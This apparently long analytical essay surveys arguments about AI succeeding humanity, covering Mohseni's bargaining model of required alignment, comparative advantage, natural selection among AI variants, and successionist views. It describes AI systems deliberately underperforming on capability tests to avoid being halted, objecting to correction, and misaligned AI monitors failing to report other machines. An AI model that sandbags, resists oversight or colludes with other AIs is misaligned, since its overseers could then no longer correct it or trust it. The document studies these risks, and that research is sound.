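Once the AI is fully independent and has nothing to fear, only alignment can keep humans above their old standard. Leaving them the restoring share costs the AI κxₕ of output and provides human welfare of 0.63. The AI will do this only if

α > κxₕ / (κxₕ + 0.63)

This lower bound holds however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the requirement is higher:

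α > κ / (κ + s/e)

where e is about 2.72. With s at 10, the figures are:

| Capability | Lower bound on alignment | Requirement if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

At a capability of 100, the AI gives up 10 units of output to provide 0.63 units of human welfare, so it must value a unit of human welfare about 16 times as much as a unit of its own output. The exact numbers mean little because α depends on the units used to measure the two payoffs, but α rises towards 1 whatever the units.

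It does depend on human productivity standing still. If AI makes human resources more productive as fast as it becomes more capable itself, s and κ rise together. Humans then need a smaller and smaller share, and the requirement under full AI bargaining power stays at about 0.73. A larger economy does not help beyond this. If total resources double, humans need only half the share they needed before, but each percentage point of the total is worth twice as much to the AI, so it gives up just as much output as before by sparing them.

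Mohseni therefore relies on what he calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as capability grows, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI rises without limit relative to its value to humans at the restoring share. A machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible fits the premise if its technology improves faster than human technology, because the number of paperclips it could make from each tonne of metal left to people grows every year. The premise excludes a machine that aims to make a million paperclips and then stop. If leaving people a tenth of the resources reduced the AI's output by only 0.01 units, an alignment of about 0.02 would be enough.

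Instrumental convergence supports part of the premise, since more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. But it does not imply that machines will have open-ended goals, or that their use for resources will exceed human productivity. When Mohseni removed the premise, the alignment typically required of a very independent AI in a strong bargaining position fell from 0.98 to 0.51. His claim that humans would need nearly perfect alignment is therefore much less secure than his claim that they would need some.

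Training may teach an AI to care about a proxy for human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are, and this would raise the requirement. If the proxy reflects only half of any real change in welfare, a bound of 0.94 rises to about 0.97.

People may also want the power to correct the AI, which matters for Barnett's argument that machines that don't need people have little reason to harm them. A machine with modest goals could easily feed everyone and still object to being corrected. Suppose that people value control and consumption equally, and that the AI expects to achieve its goal fully if nobody intervenes. If people with full control would correct it 10 per cent of the time, it needs an alignment of at least 0.17 to accept their control. If they would correct it half the time, it needs at least 0.5. More effective oversight therefore requires a more aligned machine, but the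 alignment required does not rise with the machine's capability.

### What the model assumes

Mohseni proves how the outcome depends on these quantities, but he assumes how they change. He assumes that as the AI grows more capable, it becomes more independent, humans can do it less damage relative to its output, its bargaining power rises, and a breakdown in bargaining does humans more harm.

The most plausible of these assumptions is that AI would grow more independent of people. An AI would need robots that could run the whole supply chain for computing, from the mine to the data centre, and nothing in principle prevents that. But if new tasks that only people can do kept appearing, the AI might never become independent enough to end its exchange with people. How much a conflict would harm humans is less certain, because it depends on whether the machines would want anything that people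 already use.

The formula for dividing the gains is also an assumption. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which covers negotiation between two AI systems, allows that both might commit to demands that add up to more than is available. The condition on independence and the lower bound on alignment still hold if the formula is wrong, because they describe which deals the AI could accept at all.

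### Whether comparative advantage keeps people employed

Many economists would answer that people always have something to sell. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people could still have well-paid work even if AI becomes better than people at every task. His reason is comparative advantage, which means giving up less other work to do a task than someone else would. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, because typing would take time away from making deals.

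In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by acting as an engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 an hour. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it as one would give up $2,000 of engineering. It makes sense to let the AI do the engineering and the human see the patient, for a total of $2,200.

The argument is correct, and cheap computing does not refute it. Smith points out that a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, so diverting it to lesser tasks means giving up more and more value. But the example also shows that the argument guarantees little. The AI could produce $2,000 alone, so its independence is about 0.91, and the doctor can't be paid more than the $200 she adds. If the food, land and energy that support her for an hour could instead run computing worth $300, the total without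 her would be $2,300. Whoever controlled the AI would gain by outbidding her for those resources.

Noah Smith acknowledges this exception on his blog, Noahpinion. Comparative advantage protects people only if something limits AI that does not also limit them. Computing power could be such a limit because people do not need chips to think, but energy could not, because people need it too. Smith notes that commercial agriculture already takes most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short. He thinks the danger may never arise with AI, since turning energy into computing takes extremely expensive factories. Rock's law, a rule of thumb, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

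That is a good reason to expect human work to stay valuable for some time, but a machine economy that could build its own chip factories could overcome the limit much more easily. Smith now thinks his argument supports laws that stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. Such laws might well work, but people's safety would then depend on the government enforcing them, and trade would only determine which jobs people did. Smith also assumed that people would continue to own the AI and receive its profits, and he worries that this could end.

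*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that the theory predicts neither the number of jobs nor what they will pay. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* (Am I Stronger Yet?) argues that the theory's simplifying assumptions fail when AI is powerful enough. The first, narrower objection is enough to show that AI could leave people worse off. Comparative advantage means that people add something to production, but to live as well as before, they must add more value than the resources they need would produce in other uses.

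### Competition for human partners

If several AIs wanted human help, people might play them off against each other. In Mohseni's model, rival AIs bid up the human share until the winner gains nothing from the partnership, which happens at a share of 1 − θ, where θ is the AI's independence. At an independence of 0.5, humans could get half of everything. At 0.95 they could get only 0.05, which with s at 10 leaves their welfare at 0.39, well below the old standard. Competition lets people collect the full value of their help, but that value still shrinks as AIs become more independent. Not every group of AIs would compete, since copies of one model, or systems run by a single company, might bargain together.

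People would also be competing with one another. If two identical countries can each supply a part that the AI needs, each has a reason to undercut the other until both are no better off than if they had made no deal. They could avoid this by selling jointly, as oil exporters try to do. A group that alone controlled something essential would be in a much better position.

In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls the supply of computing. With s at 10 and capability at 100, the elite stays above its old standard until independence passes 0.92, even if the AI has no alignment. For everyone else to do so, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 when it is only half independent. This is because Mohseni assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. With the elite's advantages, they too would need no alignment when the AI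 is half independent. Human control of chip factories could therefore keep the peace for a long time while most people became worse off, unless the people in control chose to share.

### Law without leverage

Hanson thought machines would respect human property because they would rely on the same law among themselves. Mohseni replies that someone must enforce the law. If another AI enforces it, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. If the machines obey because of something built into them, they are aligned in at least that respect. Salib and Goldstein propose rights to trade and own property, but such rights protect people only while trading with them is worth more than robbing them.

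Mohseni's reply weakens Hanson's argument less than it seems to. In the model, law works by raising γ, what the AI loses by breaking with humans. The damage people can do does not keep pace with machines' capabilities. But if robbing humans undermined contracts among the machines themselves, the damage would grow with the machine economy. With s at 10, machines would have a reason to respect human property if taking it would disrupt more than a tenth of their output.

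The disruption would probably not be so large. Societies have often strictly enforced property law among insiders while denying outsiders its protection. The United States enforced contracts between settlers as it took land from Native Americans, and its commerce flourished. Machines would know which owners were human, so they could take people's property without making other machines fear for their own.

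A promise made early would be more useful, because people would still have the leverage to halt the development of more independent AI, or to let it continue in return for binding terms. In Mohseni's two-stage example, people with no such promise often stop development when both sides could have gained from continuing. For an AI with no alignment, this happens in 65 per cent of the situations he considers. At an alignment of 0.8 the figure rises to 86 per cent, because the early deal is so good that people have more to lose. It falls to zero only when alignment slightly exceeds 0.995. A promise that the AI could not break would prevent all of these losses, but people would have to be sure that a much more capable AI could not find a way around it later.

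People would also have to know when they were about to lose their leverage. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, every such AI has a reason to underperform in tests, including one that means well but wants to continue its work. Suppose that continuing is worth 100 to the AI and that tests catch 30 per cent of those that hide their abilities. Hiding then has an expected benefit of 70, so the AI gains from it if the drawbacks amount to less than that. Researchers have shown that language models can deliberately do badly on capability tests. Mohseni recommends that rules for halting AI not depend on capability alone, and that people also monitor how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still comes from humans.

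### Unequal partners in nature

Very unequal partners in biology have sometimes stayed together for a long time. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in complex cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. Mohseni points out that most of their genes have since moved to the host's nucleus, which put the host in control of them. They have survived because the host needs them. After a microbe called *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do its mitochondria's essential work, it lost them entirely.

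The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a proposal by Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI might one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", much as those two microbes did. They regard the idea as speculative. If humans and AI did merge this way, conflict between them might fade, as it largely has between cells and their mitochondria. But mitochondria can no longer live outside a cell, and humans in that position would be secure only as long as the combined being needed them.

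Some partners keep cooperating because the other side punishes cheats. Bacteria in the roots of soybean plants supply nitrogen in return for sugar. In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues stopped some of the bacteria from supplying nitrogen by replacing the nitrogen around them with another gas. The plants appeared to cut the oxygen supply to those bacteria, which then reproduced less. The punishment works because the plant controls something the bacteria need. People could discipline machines in the same way as long as people controlled chips and electricity.

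Domestication looks more promising, because people protect and feed animals far less capable than themselves. By numbers, the chicken is one of the most successful birds in history, with more than 20 billion alive at any time, but most of those raised for meat die at about six weeks old. Biologists usually judge a mutualism by survival and reproduction, whereas Mohseni judges it by welfare. The chicken does well by the first standard but poorly by the second. Farm horses declined even in number once tractors replaced them. In a partnership with far more capable machines, humans would be the domesticated species, and the machines would decide how many humans to keep and how they lived.

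### Whether competition breeds selfish machines

If alignment has to keep the peace once machines no longer need people, it must last as developers copy, modify and retire AI systems. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will work against alignment. Selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems already differ, developers build new versions from old ones, and some versions attract far more users than others.

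Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if it spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one firm tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its own not to get caught breaking it. The rival's system has more options and will sometimes make more money, so other firms may copy it. An AI deeply embedded in a firm's operations is also harder to switch off, and so more likely to survive. Selfish AIs could spread in both ways without anyone wanting them to. Selection among AIs could be extremely fast, since a program that can modify itself might go through hundreds of versions in an hour.

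The mechanisms that produce kindness in nature would do little to make AIs kind to humans they no longer need. Animals help others that can return the help, but people would eventually have little to offer. Animals also help relatives when the relationship is close enough to justify the sacrifice, but AIs are much more closely related to one another than to humans. Groups of cooperators can defeat groups of selfish individuals, but a group of only AIs might defeat one that includes humans.

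Hendrycks also considers whether more intelligent machines would become more moral. This would keep people safe only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for humans, and the machines choose to act on them. An AI that concluded it should maximise total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that needed less energy.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection but deny that this makes selfishness likely. Dog breeding meets them too, but breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing, and many breeds are gentle as a result. They argue that the traits selection favors depend on who controls reproduction. As long as people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw, AI is domesticated in their sense, and its traits will depend on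 what those people want.

Competition between firms need not change this. Boudry and Friederich note that airlines have competed for decades while flying became much safer, because passengers and regulators demanded it. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works. But breeders tamed animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Domesticated machines could still be dangerous, since armies may want lethal ones, as some owners want vicious dogs.

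Deception is a greater difficulty for Boudry and Friederich. A dog can't work out what its breeder is looking for and pretend to have it, but an AI might. They reply that an AI that deceives people in order to survive must already be selfish, so deception does not explain where the selfishness came from. This is true, but the selfishness could come from instrumental convergence, and selection would then favour the systems that hid it best. Their paper leaves instrumental convergence aside, but in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry argues that it rests on contested assumptions, whereas Darwinian selection is proven to produce selfish creatures.

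The two sides largely agree about what would happen if people lost control. Boudry and Friederich say that AIs that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power would have "gone feral" and could be very dangerous. A 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, summarised in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete.

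### When selfish variants take over

Mohseni gives a simple condition for aligned machines to survive this competition. Suppose that AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share xₐ to humans, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

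σq < xₐ

For example, let aligned AIs leave humans 0.1 and let the sanction be half of a cheat's resources.

| Chance of detection | Aligned variant keeps | Misaligned variant keeps, on average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.95 | Misaligned variants spread |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.90 | Neither gains |
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.80 | Misaligned variants die out |

A more generous AI is therefore easier to displace. If aligned variants left humans 0.3, even a 40 per cent chance of detection would be too low.

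The takeover might be slow. In the first row, if variants reproduce in proportion to what they keep, a misaligned variant that starts with 1 per cent of the population needs about 85 generations to reach half. That is more than 40 years if a generation lasts six months, but less than an hour if machines produce a hundred generations an hour. People who controlled the pace of reproduction would have time to improve their monitoring.

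Mohseni's assumption that variants spread by keeping resources fits feral machines better than domesticated ones. A company choosing which model to copy may care more about whether customers trust the model than about how much the model keeps for itself. Mohseni can account for this, because he counts lost customers and retirement by developers as sanctions. Hendrycks's dispute with Boudry and Friederich is then largely about how often people will notice selfish behaviour and how severely they will punish it.

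A few AIs that care about people would not be enough to protect humans from the rest. If several AIs care about people, each would rather another supported them, and those that provide support grow more slowly than those that do not. In the model, with capability at 100 and s at 10, a single AI with some resources and an alignment of 0.96 or less eventually pushes the human share down to 0.1 or lower, however much the other AIs care.

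Using AIs as monitors is also risky because misaligned monitors may not report misaligned machines. Suppose that detection starts at 40 per cent and falls in proportion to the share of misaligned variants in the population. The variants die out if they make up less than half of the population and take over if they make up more. If detection starts at 25 per cent, they take over once they exceed a fifth. Mohseni therefore wants monitors from outside the population they watch. Humans would qualify, but they would find it harder to catch machines that had become much more capable than them.

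## Whether machines could act as successors at all

All five routes assume that machines could take over decisions from people and keep making them. Some researchers deny this, arguing that machines can never want anything, that AI will spread too slowly to escape the control of the institutions that use it, or that machines cannot run without people.

These are claims about how machines work and what will happen, so evidence can bear on them. Much of the dispute about AI risk is about such claims. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. It split each argument into premises, paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, and looked for the premises at the root of each disagreement. On average, about 40 per cent of these root disagreements concerned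 what causes what, 26 per cent concerned forecasts, and 11 per cent concerned values. Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, and most of the arguments contained at least one unspoken premise that the language models had to supply. But the paper notes that a separate project, in which opposing experts worked together for months, reached the same conclusion.

### Machines without a will

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that machines cannot have a will. According to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022), they think every AI application rests on human intentions, even if the intention is to produce random outputs. Thomson (2023) summarizes their argument in *Where this is no will there is no way*, an interview about their book: AI consists of algorithms, and algorithms cannot want anything. If they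 are right, calling machines heirs or enemies is a category mistake.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give a mathematical argument. They reason that computers run algorithms, and that algorithms implement mathematical models. They argue that nobody can build an adequate model of a human being because people and their surroundings are "non-ergodic", meaning that the average over many cases can differ from what happens in a single history.

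Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average of the two is 1.05, so a large enough crowd of players who each started with $100 would average about $13,000 after 100 rounds. But a win and a loss together multiply the money by only 0.9, so a typical player would have about 50 cents. Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems are much less regular than this gamble. An AI system learns from past data, and its good results don't guarantee later performance unless the future resembles that data. They think human life never resembles it closely enough.

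Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that this shows only that it is impossible in practice, given current mathematics, and not that it is logically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is a physical system, but object that simulating one would require the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure.

But a machine does not have to copy a brain to do what a brain does. An earlier paper by Landgrebe and Smith, *Why machines do not understand* (2023), compares AI to a weather forecast, which only partly emulates the weather. Yet forecasts are good enough to evacuate a city before a hurricane. A system without guarantees may still work, and firms often replace people with systems that make mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger argument when they say that high test scores are weak evidence of general intelligence.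 They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from a popular programming test, which found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. But they concede that bad tests do not prove their own thesis, and that models still show measurable ability on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data.

The claim about the will matters less for succession than it seems to, because war and takeover require only that machines behave as if they pursued goals. A chess program has no desires, for example, but someone who expects it to go after an undefended queen will usually be right. Human intentions also leave much of a machine's behaviour open. A person who tells an agent to make money has not chosen how it will do so, and nobody had authorised the attack on Hugging Face.

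Gradual obsolescence may not require even goal-like behaviour, because software can set rents and approve loans without pursuing anything of its own. It is less clear whether the result would be a succession. Chin and colleagues define control partly as the ability to set goals. On that definition, if machines had no goals, people could lose control without any machine gaining it, though this would leave people no better off.

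### Clever subordinates

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, disagrees with Landgrebe and Smith about what machines can do. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss a future in which AI systems do much of the scientific work. LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match human intelligence in every domain, but he expects that "we will still be their boss".

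Yann LeCun, like Steven Pinker, bases part of his argument on the fact that machines did not evolve. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) argues that AI therefore lacks the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate. But instrumental convergence requires only a goal, not an instinct, and LeCun's own designs would have goals. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he favours systems that pursue objectives within built-in guardrails and compares the risk to that of flying.

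The disagreement is therefore about whether the guardrails would work. Koçak and colleagues call the wider dispute "design versus emergence", meaning whether AI is an artefact its makers can control or a process that develops in ways they cannot foresee. They compare LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up. Personal AI assistants, for example, might block manipulative messages as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy answers that humanity would get no second chance after an existential failure. Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, so the comparison with flying supports LeCun only if early AI failures are survivable.

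LeCun also compares people and AI systems to doctoral supervisors and their students, but he acknowledges that students are meant to become independent eventually. And he says that managers who want breakthroughs should give scientists "a very long leash". If the same proved true of AI, the laboratories that interfered least would get the best results, and their managers, like Moravec's nominal owners, would be in charge only in name.

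### Slow spread through human institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to remain a tool and to change the world about as much as electricity did. They reject treating it as a separate species.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that inventions take effect slowly, in several steps. Narayanan gives examples in a set of slides with the same title. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Early users then try the products, perhaps to make simple apps, and eventually people adapt what they do. A model can improve in months, but hospitals, courts and factories need longer to rewrite rules, retrain staff and work out who is liable when something goes wrong. Electric motors provided less than 5 per cent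 of the power in American factories in 1900 and about half by 1920, and the largest gains in productivity came later, after owners had redesigned their factories around the motors.

In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that he expects the effects of AI to take decades, not months or years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, repeat that people and organisations will limit the speed of change more than AI's capabilities will. The quality of a new model therefore neither refutes nor confirms their view. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, suggest that readers who came to accept their thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it.

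This is a good argument against expecting society to change overnight, but a weaker one against succession, because slow changes can also be permanent. Electrification took decades, and no city could now do without it. Dependence on AI raises a concern that dependence on the grid does not, because people use AI to make decisions. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI could differ from earlier technologies even if its effects are gradual at first.

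### What AI does in its own laboratories

The best counter-evidence comes from AI companies, where adoption has taken months. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This matters because Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that his framework might fail if there were a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

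Anthropic's figure has serious limits, because the company used its own models to make the ratings, people supervised the work, and AI researchers are unusually keen to use AI. Leading a quarter of the work is also far from doubling its speed. If research consisted of sequential steps, and AI completed 26 per cent of the work instantly while the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74 per cent of the time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require AI to complete half the work instantly. If half the time went on waiting for experiments, automating everything else could at most double the speed. The real effect could be smaller, because Claude's work takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that it does not lead.

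There is no public evidence so far of a sustained doubling in the speed of AI research. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into an index of AI capability. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is rapid but steady. Research could still have sped up, since each further point may be harder to gain. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on two unpublished research questions in July 2026. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

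The trend could still steepen if each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. A September 2026 paper on this feedback loop, by more than 20 researchers, includes tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the magazine Exame.

Forecasts vary widely. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system will have built its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in June, experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, and expert forecasters gave 2047.

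The forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. The institute asked about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much more than automating one company's research. Clark and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in rapid progress, although the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating the pace of progress. None of these forecasts covers when machines could build a power station without help.

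### The work that still needs hands

A machine civilisation without people would have to run its whole supply chain. The table describes the main links in 2026.

| Link | What machines do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Driverless lorries haul ore at some large mines | Most maintenance and blasting, and nearly all work at small mines |
| Chips | Robots carry silicon wafers around the factory, and software controls many steps | Building, installing and repairing the production equipment |
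| Power | Software helps to balance grids, and solar farms run for long periods unattended | Mending lines, servicing power stations and building new ones |
| Construction | Robots place solar panels on a few projects | Nearly all wiring, plumbing and fitting out |
| Computer repair | Software finds faults and moves work to healthy machines | Replacing most failed parts, cables and pumps |
| Robots | Factory robots weld and lift in fixed positions, and a few humanoid robots do simple jobs | Most repairs, and manual work in unfamiliar places |

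All six of these links would have to work without people, and chipmaking may be the hardest to automate. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, ships its newest model in about 250 crates, and some 250 engineers need six months to assemble it. Few people have the skills to do this.

Robots are also scarce. Factories had about 4.7 million in 2024, roughly three times as many as a decade earlier. At that pace, reaching a billion would take more than 45 years. If robots helped build robots and their number doubled every year, it would take about eight. A billion is an arbitrary target, and machines that served only themselves might need far fewer, but the time needed to build a large number of robots depends heavily on whether they can speed up their own production.

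Machines that killed the people who repair them would struggle to keep running. In 2024, Meta reported that faults in processors or their memory had interrupted a training run on 16,384 processors 220 times in 54 days. If each interruption had meant a dead processor, about 9 per cent would have failed in a year and, without replacements, half in about seven years. Many faults are less serious than that, but without people the power supply would probably fail long before the chips did.

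Machines' physical dependence on people is therefore a strong objection to a takeover that kills everyone within the next few years. It is a much weaker objection to succession, because machines could depend on workers without obeying them. Landlords have ruled over farmers without being able to grow their own food, and machines with money could hire technicians. The technicians would have leverage only if they could refuse together, and they would lose it once robots could do their jobs. The AI researcher David Dalrymple, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, thinks an irrecoverable loss of control could come within one to five years, through economic competition or AI's psychological hold on people, but puts extinction 10 to 20 years away.

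### Many humans and many machines

Both the objections so far and many of the arguments they answer treat "humanity" and "AI" as two actors. For Chin and colleagues, a group can be in control only if its members can choose goals together. Humanity has occasionally done this, as when governments chose to eradicate smallpox and succeeded. But nobody ever chose how fast technology should advance or how many people should live on Earth. Some therefore argue that people cannot lose control of AI because they never had it. That is a fair point about humanity as a whole, but states, firms and families do control a great deal. Each can lose control separately, and one group may gain the control that another loses.

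AI systems are no more united. They come from rival companies, follow different instructions and may have conflicting goals. Copies of one model might cooperate more easily, but even in the Hugging Face attack, many of the agents did not take part.

This correction weakens Lovelock's partnership most. Even if machines as a group needed a cool planet, a single machine would gain little by sparing the people who lived where it wanted to build. The correction does less damage to Moravec's idea of inheritance, because he expected many competing firms and relied on them to police one another. His plan works only while most firms obey the law, and the first heirs would be the firms' machines and owners, not humanity at large.

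Goldstein's bargain needs someone who can make promises for each side, and nobody could do that for every human or every machine. A war would more likely be between groups of people, each with its own machines, than between humanity and machines. It might still end in succession if the winners had handed command to their machines in order to win.

A sudden takeover requires one system, or one group of copies, to get far ahead of everyone else, including other AI systems, but it does not require all AI to act as one. LeCun thinks this is unlikely because breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so rivals would have similar machines to resist with. A sudden takeover remains possible if breakthroughs spread more slowly than he expects, or if the rival machines join the leader.

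Gradual obsolescence does not require either humans or machines to be united, because competition between firms and between governments drives it. Division among people makes this route more likely, since they would have to act together to stop it.

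## Whether a peaceful succession would be acceptable

Some people would think even a nonviolent succession of humanity by machines wrong. Successionists would welcome it, even if no humans were left at the end. The two sides disagree about what makes a future good and who has the right to choose one for everybody.

### The argument and its advocates

Successionists differ among themselves, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

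1. A being matters morally because of its mind, meaning its capacity to feel, think and care about things. Its species and its physical material don't matter.
2. Machines could have these capacities to a greater degree than humans, and could exist in much larger numbers.
3. The more of these capacities a future contains, the better it is.
4. People who prefer a human future to a better machine future are therefore prejudiced in favour of their own species.

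The first premise is the least controversial. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes a principle of the transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. The principle is that if two minds work alike and are equally conscious, it makes no moral difference whether they run on silicon or living tissue. Someone can accept this and still reject the conclusion, because the principle implies only that some machines could matter as much as people.

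Google co-founder Larry Page defended succession at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page calling digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. When Musk disagreed, Page accused him of "speciesism", a word the psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970 for prejudice against animals. The public knows Page's view mainly from other people's memories.

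Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training machines through reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession by AI or by enhanced humans is inevitable. He argued that nobody governs humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He then asked people to take "the point of view of the universe", in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Living things, he said, reproduce without understanding how their minds work, whereas designers could understand intelligence and change it deliberately. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton recommended embracing this step with "courage,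 pride, and a sense of adventure".

Sutton's four steps would show that succession will happen, not that it would be good. Patel accepted all four but still wanted to know what the successors would be like. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that kinship would not make anyone comfortable handing power to a generation of Nazis. Sutton agreed that some outcomes would be worse than others. But when a reporter asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

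Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, sets the stricter condition that the machines must deserve to take over. In *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, he describes his "worthy successor" interview series as a search for posthuman minds "that deserve to steer the future". His standard is "potentia", which Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes to mean roughly the spark of life. Shapiro, who used to believe in succession himself, says Faggella thinks people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Chin and colleagues cite Faggella as a successionist who explicitly opposes tormenting or destroying humans but is open to replacing them.

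In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He asked why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further. The audience, which included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape US policy on AI, applauded loudly. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived. He said the human spirit would in a sense live on, because AI had learned from human writing.

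Some attendees disagreed. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool, and some guests hoped to merge with machines instead of being replaced by them. The organisers let Samuel name only the keynote speakers she quoted. Her article shows that successionism has reached the leading laboratories, but not how many people there believe in it.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that successionism might appeal to AI developers because it relieves the psychological strain of building something they think could end humanity. It lets them see themselves as heroes whatever happens. This may well explain why some of them believe it, but it has no bearing on whether they are right. Their opponents want to live, which is an equally obvious motive for rejecting the idea.

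### Who counts as a successionist

Torres argues that the label "AI successionism" is misleading because it hides a much wider movement. Torres calls the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that include transhumanism and effective altruism. According to Torres, most people who hold this worldview want posthumans to take over from our species. They object to AI successionism only because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, not machines built from scratch.

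In Torres's view, this agenda is first to create or become a new species, and then to replace humanity with it. Torres acknowledges that some people accept the first step and reject the second, but finds their hope of coexistence implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted.

The people Torres criticises mostly describe their aims differently. Altman presents merging with machines as a way for people to survive. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has written that uploaded minds carry risks but "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky asking whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around, but Yudkowsky is better known for trying to stop machines from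 killing everyone. In *The penalty of Adams*, a review of two critical books, Ćirković (2026) rejects the pairing of transhumanism with hostility to humanity as a "false symmetry".

Torres has a point about consequences, since the end of ordinary humanity would be just as final if the successors had once been human. But Torres infers what these people want partly from what Torres expects to happen. Someone can sincerely want enhanced and ordinary humans to live side by side and be wrong to think they would. Samuel's article, which Torres criticises, also distinguishes successionists from transhumanists and describes both.

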